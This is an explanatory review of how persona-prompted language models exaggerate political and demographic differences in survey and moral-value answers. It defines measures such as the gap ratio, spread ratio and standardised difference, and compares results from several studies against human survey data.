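# Caricature and exaggerated group differences in the value answers of persona-prompted language models

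## What counts as a caricature of a group's values, and how is it measured?

A persona prompt tells a language model to answer as a member of a stated group or as a person with a stated profile. A typical example, from *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (Bang, Kim and Min, 2026), begins "You are a 45-year-old White man" and goes on to describe him as a strong Republican. Researchers then give the model survey questions, repeat this for hundreds of profiles, and treat the answers as those of a simulated public. They use this simulated public to pre-test questionnaires or to try to predict how people will react to a message.

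A simulated public is useful only if its liberals, conservatives and older women resemble the real ones. In many comparisons, the simulated groups differ from each other more than the human groups do, most clearly when the groups are political, and the members of each simulated group agree with one another more than real members do. Critics call this a caricature, but the word covers several distinct errors, and researchers have to measure each one differently.

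A value answer is a model's response to a question about what is right, important or desirable, usually on a fixed scale such as 1 to 7. The default answer is the same model's answer to the same question with no persona, and the persona shift is the answer under the persona minus the default answer. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026) measured this shift by running the same models twice over American questions from the World Values Survey, a questionnaire that social scientists put to people in many countries. Only the demographic clauses of the prompt differed between the two runs, so any difference in the answers was the effect of the persona. The effect depended on the model (Qwen3-4B moved more from item to item than Llama-2-13B). Over all the questions, the personas did not consistently improve accuracy, so a persona can evidently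 move a model's answers a good deal without bringing them closer to those of the people it describes.

### The questionnaires

Four instruments recur in this literature. One is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (MFQ; Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2008), which scores a person on five foundations of morality: harm/care, fairness/reciprocity, in-group/loyalty, authority/respect and purity/sanctity. For half of the thirty scored items, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). One such consideration is "Whether or not someone showed a lack of respect for authority". For the other half, they rate their agreement with a statement, also from 0 to 5. Each foundation has six items, so scores run from 0 to 30. Two unscored items, one about being good at math, are included to catch people who are not paying attention.

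The average politically moderate American scores 20.2 on harm, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on purity. Liberals generally score a little higher on harm and fairness and much lower on loyalty, authority and purity, and conservatives show roughly the opposite pattern. The direction of these differences is well known, and a model may well have learned it from its training text, but it is an open question whether the model also gets their size right.

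The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory sorts human values into ten kinds: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Respondents read short portraits of people and rate how much each person is like them. An item for power begins "It is important to him/her to be rich." *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) compares versions with 21, 40 and 57 items. The 57-item version divides the ten values into nineteen narrower ones. The 21-item version takes most people two to five minutes and is part of the European Social Survey.

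In the 21-item version, each value score is the mean of two or three ratings on a six-point scale. GESIS, the German social science institute that documents the scale, recommends subtracting each person's average over all 21 items from each of their value scores before comparing groups. Some people call nearly every portrait "like me", and this centring removes the effect of that habit, leaving the importance of each value relative to the others. Centring matters for personas too, because if a model playing an older woman rates every portrait one point higher than it does by default, all ten raw value scores shift while the centred scores stay the same.

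The other two instruments are large American surveys. The American National Election Studies (ANES) interviews Americans before and after presidential elections. ANES (2026) released the complete data from its 2024 study in May 2026. Many of its issue questions use a seven-point scale with a description at each end. On health insurance, 1 means a government plan that covers everyone's medical costs and 7 means private insurance. Respondents place themselves on the scale, or reply that they haven't thought much about it, and then place each presidential candidate on the same scale. The survey also includes a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate a politician or party from 0 to 100 degrees, where 50 means neither warm nor cold.

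NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, has run the General Social Survey (GSS) since 1972. In the latest round, respondents answered interviewers or filled in web forms between April and December 2024, according to NORC's *America's Social Mirror* (2025). On one item, *eqwlth*, respondents choose a number from 1 (the government ought to reduce income differences between rich and poor) to 7 (it should not concern itself with them).

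The 2024 answers to that item give an idea of how much real people disagree. Of the 2,161 respondents who chose a number, 32% chose 1, 16% chose 7, 15% chose the midpoint, and the rest were spread across the other four points. Based on the raw counts, the mean is 3.4 and the standard deviation (SD, roughly the typical distance of an answer from the mean) is 2.2. The largest possible SD on a seven-point scale is 3, which would occur if half the respondents chose 1 and half chose 7.

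### Exaggeration, invention and flattening

If real conservatives average one point higher than real liberals on some item and a model puts them two points higher, it has exaggerated a real difference. If older and younger women give the same average answer to another item and the model puts them a point apart, it has invented a difference. The two errors can look the same in practice, since the simulated groups are too far apart in both cases, but they call for different explanations. To exaggerate a difference, the model must have learned something about what sets the groups apart. Unlike an invented difference, an exaggerated one has what psychologists who study stereotypes call a kernel of truth, because its direction is right and only its size is inflated.

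Flattening means understating how much the members of a group disagree with one another. Real conservatives disagree about income differences and health insurance, for example. If simulated conservatives all answer 6, the model has lost that disagreement, even if 6 is the correct average. Flattening is separate from exaggerating the gap between groups, and a model can make either error without the other.

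The literature uses "flattening" inconsistently. In *Necessary for What?* (2026), an audit of simulated answers to two surveys, it refers to differences between groups that shrink toward zero. The audit found that the median model's differences were about a fifth of the size that respondents had reported. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) uses the word in the same way but reports that models exaggerate these differences. Neither paper uses it to mean lost disagreement within a group, which is its only meaning below. A gap between groups that comes out too small is called an understated gap.

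### Caricature in free text

The most developed definition of caricature in this field applies to open-ended writing. Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023), in *CoMPosT*, take it from a 1975 account of caricature in pictures. A caricature must individuate its subject, so that a viewer can tell who it is, and it must exaggerate the features that make the subject recognizable. A cartoonist who gives an enormous nose to a man with a small one has drawn a bad likeness rather than a caricature. Individuation alone is not a fault, because people from different groups do hold different opinions on some topics.

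The framework is named after the context, model, persona and topic that define a simulation. To score a simulation, Cheng and colleagues have the model write 100 texts from each of three prompts. The target prompt has both a persona and a topic, for instance a conservative who comments on health in an online forum. A second prompt keeps the topic but replaces the conservative with "a person", and a third keeps the conservative but drops the topic.

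To measure individuation they convert the texts into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and train a classifier to separate the conservative's comments on health from the plain person's. Its accuracy on texts held back from training is the score, and 0.5 is chance. To measure exaggeration they find the words that statistically distinguish the conservative without a topic from the person on the topic. The embeddings of these words define an axis with the topic at one end and the persona at the other. Each set of texts has an average position on that axis (its cosine similarity to it), and the score is

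exaggeration = (target − person on topic) / (persona without topic − person on topic).

The score is 0 when the conservative writes about health as anyone would. It is 1 when the comments are as close to the persona's end of the scale as comments the model writes for a conservative given no topic.

Cheng and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4 with fifteen personas in two settings, the online forum and an interview built from contentious Pew survey questions with the answer options removed. The classifier distinguished every persona from the plain "person" better than chance, and its mean accuracy in the interviews was above 0.95 for all of them. The exaggeration scores varied more. In the forum, they were highest for the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. The top five in the interviews were the same, except that the 80-year-old replaced the Black persona.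 The plain "man" and "woman" personas scored low.

Broad topics such as health or relationships also drew more caricature than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics drew more than controversial ones. Scores fell as the researchers narrowed the topic of health through five levels of detail. They give the example of a prompt about computers and electronics, where GPT-4 wrote about computers when simulating a "person" but about identity and activism when simulating a nonbinary person.

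These scores have two limits. Text with a low score can still contain stereotypes, because the method measures only how far the persona crowds out the topic. GPT-4's "woman" persona had one of the lower scores, yet when given no topic it wrote happily about a new vacuum cleaner. For a question about group differences, the more serious limit is that the calculation uses no human text. The score shows that GPT-4's conservative persona sounds much the same on health as it does in general. Only a comparison with real conservatives could show whether they sound different.

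None of this applies to questionnaires, because an answer of 6 has no words to embed and cannot wander off topic. But thousands of people have answered the same items on the same scale, so a researcher can compare the model with the group it is supposed to represent. Such comparisons don't cover open-ended text, and Cheng and colleagues raise another objection to relying on them, which is that a model may have memorised published survey results from its training data. A good match on an old, well-known item is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

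### Measures for answers on a scale

For two groups, A and B, where A has the higher human mean, the group gap is the mean of A minus the mean of B. The gap ratio is the simulated group gap divided by the human group gap. A ratio of 1 means the two gaps are equal. Above 1, the model exaggerates the difference, which is what caricature means for survey data. Between 0 and 1 it understates the difference, and below 0 it reverses the order of the groups. An invented difference has no gap ratio because the human gap is zero, so one can only report the simulated gap, in scale points.

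The gap ratio does not measure overall accuracy. A model that places both liberals and conservatives a full point too far to the left still has a gap ratio of exactly 1.

The spread ratio is the standard deviation of answers within a simulated group divided by that within the human group, and a value below 1 means flattening. It needs more care than the gap ratio because simulated spread can have two sources. Personas in the same group differ in age, education, religion and other traits, and the model may answer differently for each. The model may also give different answers to the same prompt.

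Now imagine a model with no randomness at all that knows the true average answer for every profile and always gives it. Its group means would be perfect. Its spread would still be far too small, because people with identical profiles disagree. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) estimates how much spread profiles can account for, using 462,000 records from the World Values Survey. It groups respondents into cells with the same persona description and applies the law of total variance, by which

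variance of the cell averages = total variance − average variance within cells.

If profiles accounted for 10% of the variance in a group's answers, the perfectly informed model would have a spread ratio of √0.10, or 0.32. A model can therefore have a low spread ratio because it answers with averages, as well as because it underestimates how much the group's members differ.

Randomness creates the opposite difficulty. A model that rolled dice would have plenty of spread and no persons behind it. Bang and colleagues therefore check test-retest reliability, which is how closely the same respondent's answers agree when a question comes up twice. For simulated respondents they compute it as

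reliability = variance between persons / (variance between persons + variance within persons),

and they divide the result by the human figure, which they take from panels in which people answered the same items again after an interval, ten days in one of them. A spread ratio near 1 is good news only if this reliability is near the human level too. They also measure constraint, which is how strongly a person's opinion on one issue predicts their opinion on another. Their index is the average size of the correlation between answers from different domains, such as climate policy and veterans' health care. Constraint can be wrong when every item has the right mean and the right spread, since it depends on which answers occur together in one person.

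Many papers report a single figure that mixes the gap with the spread. One of these is the standardised difference,

d = group gap / SD within the groups.

Its attraction is that it has no units, so a gap on a 0–5 moral item and a gap on a 0–100 thermometer become comparable. But a comparison of the model's d with the human d brings in both errors together:

model d / human d = gap ratio / spread ratio.

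If a model gets the group means exactly right but produces half the correct spread within each group, d doubles even though the model has not exaggerated the distance between the groups.

The share of variance explained by group has the same property. It is the part of all the disagreement in a sample that disappears once one knows which group each person belongs to. For two groups of equal size and equal spread it follows directly from d. Each group mean lies half a gap away from the overall mean, so the variance between groups is gap²/4. The variance within groups is SD². The share is the former divided by the sum of both, and after division of every term by SD² this becomes

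share = d² / (d² + 4).

*When Synthetic Users Fail* uses the model's share minus the human share as an index of stereotyping. Its most striking case is confidence in banks. Political views explain about 1.5% of the real variation in the GSS and up to about 67% in a model, which the paper calls roughly a forty-fold exaggeration. The arithmetic is right, but the gap between the simulated camps grows by much less than the share does. Under the formula, 1.5% corresponds to a d of 0.25 and 67% to a d of 2.85, an eleven- to twelvefold increase. If the model had also halved the spread within each camp, the gap in raw answers would be a little under six times the human one. The conversion is rough, because political views come in more than two categories of unequal size. The share alone does not show whether a model has exaggerated a very small difference sixfold or forty-fold.

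### The kernel-of-truth equation

Another way to express exaggeration comes from research on human stereotypes. Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, apply it to models that estimate where the American parties stand. The idea is that a judge who thinks about group A cannot help contrasting it with group B, and so pushes A away from B:

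predicted mean of A = (1 + γ) × mean of A − γ × mean of B.

The means on the right are the human ones. When γ = 0, the prediction equals A's true mean. When γ = 0.5, it overshoots that mean by half the distance between the two groups' means. γ is therefore the prediction error divided by the gap between the human means, and it is positive when the error is in the direction away from the other group.

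To get from γ to the gap ratio, write the same equation for B:

predicted mean of B = (1 + γ) × mean of B − γ × mean of A.

Subtract this from the equation for A. The terms in A add up to (1 + 2γ) × mean of A and the terms in B to −(1 + 2γ) × mean of B, so

predicted gap = (1 + 2γ) × human gap.

The gap ratio is therefore 1 + 2γ. A γ of 0.5 doubles the distance between the groups, because each group moves away from the other by half the original distance. A γ of −0.5 makes the groups identical, and a lower γ reverses their positions.

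The step assumes that γ is the same for both groups. If it isn't, the gap ratio is 1 plus the sum of the two groups' γ values. Both values should be computed, as the model that places everyone too far to the left shows. Its positive γ for liberals would, on its own, suggest exaggeration, but its γ for conservatives is negative and of the same size, so the sum is zero.

### An invented example

Suppose equal numbers of liberals and conservatives answer an item on a seven-point scale. The human means are 3.0 for liberals and 5.0 for conservatives, with an SD of 1.5 within each group. A model prompted with liberal and conservative personas produces means of 2.2 and 5.9, with an SD of 0.8 within each group.

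| | People | Model | Model / people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of liberals | 3.0 | 2.2 | |
| Mean of conservatives | 5.0 | 5.9 | |
| Group gap | 2.0 | 3.7 | 1.85 (gap ratio) |
| SD within each group | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.53 (spread ratio) |
| Standardised difference d | 1.33 | 4.63 | 3.47 |
| Share explained by group | 31% | 84% | 2.7 |

Dividing each group's error by the human gap of 2.0 points gives a γ of 0.40 for liberals (0.8 points too low) and 0.45 for conservatives (0.9 points too high). Adding both values to 1 gives the gap ratio of 1.85. Dividing that by the spread ratio of 0.53 gives the factor by which d rises.

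In this example, the model's exaggeration of the gap between groups and its flattening of variation within them contribute almost equally to the share's rise from 31% to 84%. With the model's gap of 3.7 and the human SD of 1.5, the share would be 60%. With the human gap of 2.0 and the model's SD of 0.8, it would be 61%. A researcher who reported only the share could not tell how much each contributed.

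Liberals and conservatives overlap far less on this item in the simulated public than they do among real people. If answers followed bell curves, a randomly chosen liberal would hold a more conservative opinion than a randomly chosen conservative in about one in six human pairs, but in fewer than one in a thousand simulated pairs.

The example also shows how a group gap differs from a persona shift. Suppose the model's default answer is 3.2. The liberal persona then shifts it by −1.0 and the conservative persona by +2.7. The two personas are about equally distorted, with errors of 0.8 and 0.9 when measured against real people, but the conservative shift is much larger because the default happens to lie closer to the liberals. The gap ratio does not depend on the default, which cancels out when one persona shift is subtracted from the other. A single persona shift does depend on it, and Cheng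 and colleagues warn that a model's default is not neutral, since earlier work has found that it leans toward Western, white and masculine perspectives.

### Where the measures mislead

The gap ratio divides by the difference between two human means, both estimated from samples. If each group in the example had 100 respondents, the human gap of 2.0 would have a margin of error of about ±0.4, and the true gap ratio could lie anywhere from 1.5 to 2.3, which is tolerable. With a human gap of 0.3 and the same margin, the interval for the gap includes zero, so we can't tell from the ratio whether the model's answers exaggerate a small difference or create one that doesn't exist. A few such items can badly distort the mean ratio for a questionnaire, so the median is safer. As a check, Bang and colleagues compute every ratio between two separate samples of real people and call the result the human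 floor. These ratios were 0.98 to 1.09 for the party gap, 1.00 to 1.04 for the SD within parties, and 1.01 to 1.20 for the share explained by party. A model whose share is 1.15 times the human one falls within that last range, so the result is not evidence of caricature.

A model's answers can have a modestly smaller spread than people's without missing any real disagreement, because human answers contain noise. People misread items, waver and tick the wrong box, which widens the human SD. This affects short scales most. Schwartz reports an average internal consistency of 0.57 for the ten value scores of the 21-item PVQ and 0.77 for the 57-item version, on an index where 1 would mean that the items of a score agree perfectly. If only 70% of the variance in a human group reflected lasting differences of opinion, a model that reproduced those differences exactly and added no noise would have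 a spread ratio of √0.70, or 0.84.

The ends of the response scale limit how much a model can exaggerate a difference between groups. Two groups on a seven-point scale can be at most 6 points apart, so human means of 3 and 5 allow a gap ratio of up to 3, while human means of 2 and 6 allow no more than 1.5. The ratio therefore has to look moderate on the items that divide people most. The scale may also leave more room for error in one direction than the other. In the 2012 European Social Survey, with answers from 54,673 people, the PVQ portrait of somebody who wants everyone treated equally had a mean of 4.97 out of 6. A persona that overrates equality can exceed that average by about one point, while a persona that underrates it can fall short by nearly four. A model may therefore seem to distort one group more than another only because of the scale.

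An extreme mean also limits the spread. On a scale from 1 to 7, a group with mean m cannot have an SD larger than √((m − 1)(7 − m)). At a mean of 6.8 that limit is 1.08, so against a human SD of 1.5 the spread ratio has to be 0.72 or lower. Part of the flattening in very extreme personas is therefore a by-product of the exaggeration. The limit does not explain the flattening in the invented example, where the mean is 5.9, the limit is 2.3 and the model's SD is 0.8.

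The last problem is comparing answers to different questions. ANES asks respondents separately where they stand and where the candidates stand. Jeoung and colleagues take as their human baseline the places that Democrats and Republicans gave themselves, and compare it with the places that models gave to the Democratic and Republican parties. A party may hold more extreme positions than its average voter, in which case a model that places it there has made no error. When people in the same study placed the parties, their γ averaged 0.44 over the ANES items, which amounts to a gap ratio of nearly 1.9 with no model involved. A fair comparison sets a persona's own answer against real voters' answers about themselves, or a model's placement of a party against people's placement of it.

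## How much more extreme are simulated partisans than real ones on political questions?

In the most recent comparison, simulated Democrats and Republicans were 1.4 to 2.2 times as far apart as real ones. Older estimates range from about half the human gap to more than six times that gap, and much of this variation comes from differences in how researchers wrote their prompts and calculated their ratios.

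### ChatGPT on the feeling thermometer

In 2023, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues ran one of the first large tests. They had ChatGPT 3.5 play each of 7,530 people who had answered the ANES in 2016 or 2020 (*Supporting Information for Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, 2024). The prompt stated the year and the person's age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. The model then rated sixteen groups on the feeling thermometer, thirty times for each person. The groups included the two parties, liberals, conservatives, Christians and Muslims.

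Across the whole sample, the model's mean for every group was within one standard deviation of the real mean. The match was worse within parties, with errors of 10 to 20 degrees. Simulated Democrats in particular were warmer toward liberals and colder toward conservatives than real Democrats are. When a model's errors for the two parties run in opposite directions, they cancel in the overall average, so an accurate national average is no evidence that the simulated partisans are realistic.

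The study's figures also give a rough gap ratio. In 2012, real partisans rated their own party 47.4 degrees above the other one. This difference was 55.2 degrees in the combined 2016 and 2020 data (7.8 more than in 2012) and 59.9 among the ChatGPT personas (12.5 more than in 2012). If the parties are equal in size, it equals the gap between the two groups' ratings of a party, averaged over both parties. The gap ratio is therefore only 1.09 (59.9/55.2). Across individuals, the difference had an SD of 31.4 degrees among people and 16.1 among personas, a spread ratio of 0.51. On this measure, ChatGPT 3.5 nearly matched the real distance between the parties but produced only about half of the variation among partisans.

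A researcher who trusted such data would plan far too small a survey. Detecting the rise since 2012 with near certainty (99% power) would take 299 partisans based on the ANES figures, but only 33 based on the ChatGPT figures.

In the first run of the experiment, in April 2023 with a shorter prompt, the simulated gaps between the parties and between liberals and conservatives were about 6.5 times as large as the real ones. Bisbee and colleagues later moved this finding out of the main article because reruns of the same prompt after an update to ChatGPT gave weaker and less consistent results. Their summary statistics also averaged the ratios of individual respondents, and they note that people who rate both parties almost equally inflate such an average. A ratio of average party gaps could not reach 6.5, because real partisans already rate the parties 55 degrees apart on a 100-degree scale,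 which limits the ratio to 1.8 at most.

The exaggeration largely disappeared when the prompt began with "I am" instead of "You are", but the ratings then matched those of the real respondents less well overall. GPT-4 did no better than its predecessor. Falcon-40B, an open model of the time, understated the gap. Its personas rated their own party only about 30 degrees above the other, a gap ratio of 0.54. Falcon often failed to produce a usable number, so the researchers asked ten times per person and averaged the usable answers. Answers with a large random component drift toward the middle of the scale, which alone would narrow the gap between the parties.

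*From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) found the thermometer result again with another model, GPT-4o mini. With a full persona, the model exaggerated partisans' feelings about parties and candidates. When enough of the persona's details were removed, the gap between simulated partisans became smaller than the gap between real ones.

### Newer models on policy questions

Bang and colleagues tested much newer models on three American surveys. The first, CEK, has 14 seven-point items on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, which 622 online workers answered. The second uses 12 items from the 2024 GSS on subjects such as redistribution, guns, abortion and confidence in institutions, with 856 respondents. In the third, HM, 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas. Each persona prompt gave a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party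 and ideology.

The table shows four statistics of the simulated public, each divided by the same statistic for real people. The last row gives the human floor, which is the same ratios calculated between two samples of people.

| Model and survey | Party gap | SD within parties | Share explained by party | Constraint across issue domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, CEK | 1.84 | 0.91 | 3.18 | 1.73 |
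| Qwen3.8-27B, GSS | 1.39 | 0.83 | 2.46 | 2.36 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, HM | 1.55 | 0.87 | 2.74 | 1.58 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, CEK | 1.76 | 0.56 | 4.30 | 2.80 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, GSS | 1.56 | 0.63 | 3.21 | 3.23 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B, HM | 1.76 | 0.62 | 3.70 | 2.04 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol, CEK | 2.23 | 0.41 | 7.56 | 4.65 |
| Two human samples | 0.98–1.09 | 1.00–1.04 | 1.01–1.20 | 0.98–1.08 |

For the human floor, the researchers randomly split each survey's respondents into two halves and compared them on 200 random subsamples, so any departure from 1 in that row is sampling error. The smallest party gap of any model, 1.39, is well outside the human range, as is every other model figure in the table.

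The two errors contribute differently from model to model. The standardised difference for Qwen on CEK is about 2.0 times the human one, and nearly all of the increase comes from the distance between the parties. For GPT-6.1-Sol it is about 5.4 times the human one, and flattening contributes slightly more to the increase than distance does.

Constraint, in the last column, shows the models' dependence on party from another side. Suppose that party is the only thing connecting a person's opinions on climate and on veterans' care, and that it explains a share *s* of the variance in each. The correlation between the two opinions is then

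√s × √s = s.

If party were the only thing connecting people's opinions, a model that tripled the share would also triple the correlation. In nearly every row of the table, the correlation rises less than the share, presumably because other things also connect real people's opinions. But it always rises, by a factor of 1.6 to 4.6. Once you know a simulated person's party, there is little left to learn about their politics, whereas real Democrats and Republicans hold more mixed sets of opinions.

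GPT-6.1-Sol is the most extreme model on all four statistics, but the experiment can't show that the problem grows with capability, because the models were tested differently. The two open models answered each item separately, and the researchers read the probability of every answer option directly. These probabilities weren't available for GPT-6.1-Sol through the interface they used, so it answered all 14 items for each persona in one call. A model that has its earlier answers in view can keep later ones consistent with them, which would raise the correlations and perhaps the party gap too. People also fill in a questionnaire in one sitting and remember what they said, so it is reasonable to compare GPT-6.1-Sol with people, but the comparison with the other models remains a problem. GPT-6.1-Sol also ran on only one of the three surveys and at its low setting for reasoning effort. Bang and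 colleagues do show that a frontier model of late 2026 still has the problem.

### Thirty policy issues and many models

Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) ran a broader but rougher test in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*. They asked models whether each of 17,673 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study would support or oppose the policies in 30 of its questions. The paper is an unfinished draft. Its abstract mentions 18 models, but its tables list up to 31, from very small open ones to commercial ones such as Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash.

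The best models got 72% of individual answers right, making about a third fewer errors than one would by always guessing the majority opinion. In the draft, GPT-3.5's average error in the percentage supporting a policy was 10 points for the whole public, 18 for Democrats, 17 for independents and 30 for Republicans. If the three groups' errors all went in the same direction, the error for the whole public would be about 21 points. It was about half that, so the model must have erred in opposite directions for different groups on many issues, as one would expect if it exaggerated their differences.

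The researchers ran the same regressions on the real and simulated answers, with the respondents' characteristics as predictors, to find out what the models relied on. Party had much more weight in the simulated answers on every issue, and the models used the other characteristics much less accurately. Bisbee and colleagues had found something similar with ChatGPT 3.5. In their study, 48% of the regression coefficients differed significantly from those in the ANES, and about a third of the coefficients that differed had the wrong sign.

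Shor and colleagues also used all 30 answers to place each real and simulated respondent on a single left–right line, at what political scientists call an ideal point. In 26 of 27 models the simulated parties were too far apart on this line, with a median excess of 208%. This figure is not comparable with the gap ratios of about 2 in the table above, because the distance between ideal points rises with constraint as well as with the party gap on each issue. A respondent who takes the party's side on all 30 issues gets an extreme ideal point even though each answer is only a yes or a no.

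Some companies have promoted simulated respondents as a way to reach groups that pollsters rarely find. The draft rejects this idea in a section titled "Can LLMs model rare profiles? No...just no," but its numbers are less clear-cut. They come from GPT-3.5 alone, and the rarest group is 121 Black Republicans. The model's average error for them was 27 points, slightly lower than for Republicans in general. However, it picked the side most of them were on for only 50% of the issues, no better than chance, compared with 80% for all Republicans. With 121 people, the survey's own percentages have a margin of error of up to 9 points, so the true majority is uncertain on closely divided issues. For the 1,682 Black Democrats, the average error was 21 points, against 18 for all Democrats. This figure is more reliable, and the gap is smaller than the section title suggests. On the thermometer, Black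 Republicans were also among the groups whose feelings ChatGPT 3.5 exaggerated most.

The draft's last experiment varied only the order of the facts in each profile. GPT-3.5 answered as the same 200 people a hundred times, with each person's facts in a new random order every time. Support for allowing abortion only in cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%. Across the 30 issues, the highest and lowest results were 6 to 20 points apart, though a typical run was only 1 to 4 points from the average. A researcher who tries only one order can't know whether the result is typical. Nobody has yet reported how much the party gap itself changes with the order, which one would need to know to judge a gap ratio from a single prompt.

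### Is the right caricatured more than the left?

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, conclude that simulated partisans are more extreme than real ones. They took 1,186 users of X (formerly Twitter) who had posted about the 2024 presidential election, and had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families reply to the same posts as these users. One version of the prompt gave the model only the user's political leaning, as a number between −1 (left) and 1 (right). The other gave the user's name, self-description and 30 earlier posts, and the model had to infer the leaning. A classifier then labelled every reply, human or generated, as pro-Democratic, pro-Republican or neutral.

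Stating a user's political leaning had little effect. When DeepSeek was given only this leaning, about 45% of the replies it wrote for Republican-leaning users were pro-Republican. With the users' earlier posts, the share rose to 95%. The posts also reduced DeepSeek's share of neutral replies from 71% to 13% for users whom the classifier had found to be neutral. When given the posts, most models also used more hashtags and emojis than the users did, and the Gemini models used more insults.

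The evidence that models exaggerate the right more than the left is weaker. It comes mostly from the paper's charts, and the counts in its supplement, if anything, suggest the opposite. Among the human replies, 20% were pro-Democratic and 32% pro-Republican. Among DeepSeek's replies based on earlier posts, 63% were pro-Democratic and 29% pro-Republican. All six models wrote more than twice as many pro-Democratic replies as the real users, and fewer pro-Republican ones. DeepSeek also used about 19 times as many hashtags per pro-Democratic reply as people did, and about 14 times as many per pro-Republican reply. The real replies contain so few hashtags (27 on one side and 49 on the other) that chance could explain the difference between 19 and 14.

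Posts also differ as evidence from survey answers. Everyone who takes a survey has to answer the question about health insurance, but a committed Republican on X can reply to a political post with a joke, which the classifier will label neutral because it expresses no support for a party or candidate. A model whose every reply is partisan therefore exaggerates how often people display their politics. Its opinions may be no more extreme than theirs, and with only three labels the method could not detect it if they were. The users are also unusual, since each had posted about the election at least 50 times. Posts can, however, show caricature that a questionnaire cannot detect. For example, DeepSeek used a rainbow emoji nearly 20 times as often as real users did.

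Survey data do not settle which party models exaggerate more, either. In the draft by Shor and colleagues, the median error in the percentage supporting a policy is larger for Republicans than for Democrats in every model. For GPT-4.1 nano, it is 24 points for Republicans and 8 for Democrats. But in 18 of 27 models, the ideal points of simulated Democrats are further from the real ones than those of simulated Republicans. The first result may arise partly because percentages can't go below 0 or above 100, which leaves more room for exaggeration where a party is split than where nearly all its members agree. A general lean to the left in a model's answers would also distort the comparison by making Democrats look more exaggerated than Republicans.

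Other studies find exaggeration on both sides. On moral questionnaires, Jeoung and colleagues found that models placed Republicans too high and Democrats too low. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), a Democratic chatbot and a Republican chatbot both expressed more extreme views on green consumption than the people they represented. In the same study, 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans guessed the other side's answers. Republicans were nearly right, but Democrats underestimated Republicans' interest in green products by 1.49 standard deviations, a much larger error than the Republican chatbot's. Together, these findings do not show which party models exaggerate more.

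### American parties, stated in the prompt

All of these party comparisons use American data, and in most of them the prompt states the person's party. When Bisbee and colleagues removed party, ideology and the other political details from their prompt but kept the demographic ones, ChatGPT's ratings became almost unrelated to those of the real respondents. A 10-degree difference between two real people corresponded to a difference of about 6 degrees between their simulated counterparts with the full prompt, and less than 1 degree without the political details. The party gaps in this section therefore show how a model responds to the word "Republican" or "Democrat", and are little evidence of how it would portray someone described only as a 60-year-old woman with a college degree. The simulated X users are a partial exception, because the models exaggerated their politics without being told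 their party, although the users' own posts usually made it obvious.

The United States is also unusual because it has two large parties, and party divides people more than anything else on the issues in these surveys. Bang and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether their findings extend to countries with many parties, or to attitudes outside politics. Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play respondents from 35 countries, but they left politics out of those prompts and measured how many individual answers matched, so their results don't measure party gaps.

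Some of the apparent exaggeration may come from the age of the survey data. The prompts for ChatGPT stated the year of the survey, but those that Bang and colleagues print do not, and the CEK answers come from a study published in 2018. If the parties have moved apart since then, a model that describes today's partisans accurately would seem to exaggerate the views of those surveyed. Both open models had their lowest gap ratios on the most recent data, the 2024 GSS, but this is weak evidence because the items and answer scales also differ between the surveys. Even on the 2024 data, the simulated parties were 39% and 56% too far apart, and two years of political change seem unlikely to explain that.

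## Which moral values are exaggerated most when a model speaks for a party?

Models exaggerate the differences between liberals and conservatives most on fairness and authority. They tend to exaggerate least on purity, the value on which real liberals and conservatives differ most. This ranking comes from four models released in 2023 and a single set of human answers, and other studies support only parts of it.

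### How far apart real liberals and conservatives are

In *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) gave the MFQ to 2,212 American visitors to the research website Project Implicit. Of these, 1,174 described themselves as liberal and 500 as conservative. Scores in the table are averages of the two halves of the questionnaire and run from 0 to 5. The last two columns give the standardised difference *d* for each half.

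| Foundation | Liberals | Conservatives | Gap | *d*, relevance of considerations | *d*, agreement with statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 3.77 | 3.21 | −0.56 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| Fairness | 3.77 | 3.08 | −0.69 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Loyalty | 2.23 | 2.52 | +0.30 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Authority | 2.42 | 3.23 | +0.82 | 0.54 | 1.36 |
| Purity | 1.98 | 3.03 | +1.05 | 0.72 | 1.34 |

The groups overlap a good deal. If scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen conservative agrees more with the purity statements than a randomly chosen liberal in 83% of pairs. The liberal rates harm as more relevant to right and wrong in 68% of pairs. The groups hardly differ in how relevant they find loyalty (54%). Four of the conservatives' five scores are within 0.2 points of each other.

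The size of these gaps depends on who answers. Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, combined 89 samples with nearly 34,000 people, plus about 193,000 visitors to the website YourMorals.org. The basic differences held up, but the website's effects looked inflated, at about double those of the independent samples according to Young (2021), in *Do liberals and conservatives really have different moral foundations?*, an article on the meta-analysis. People who seek out a morality questionnaire probably hold stronger political views than most. A model that doubled the ordinary gap could therefore look accurate when compared with YourMorals data.

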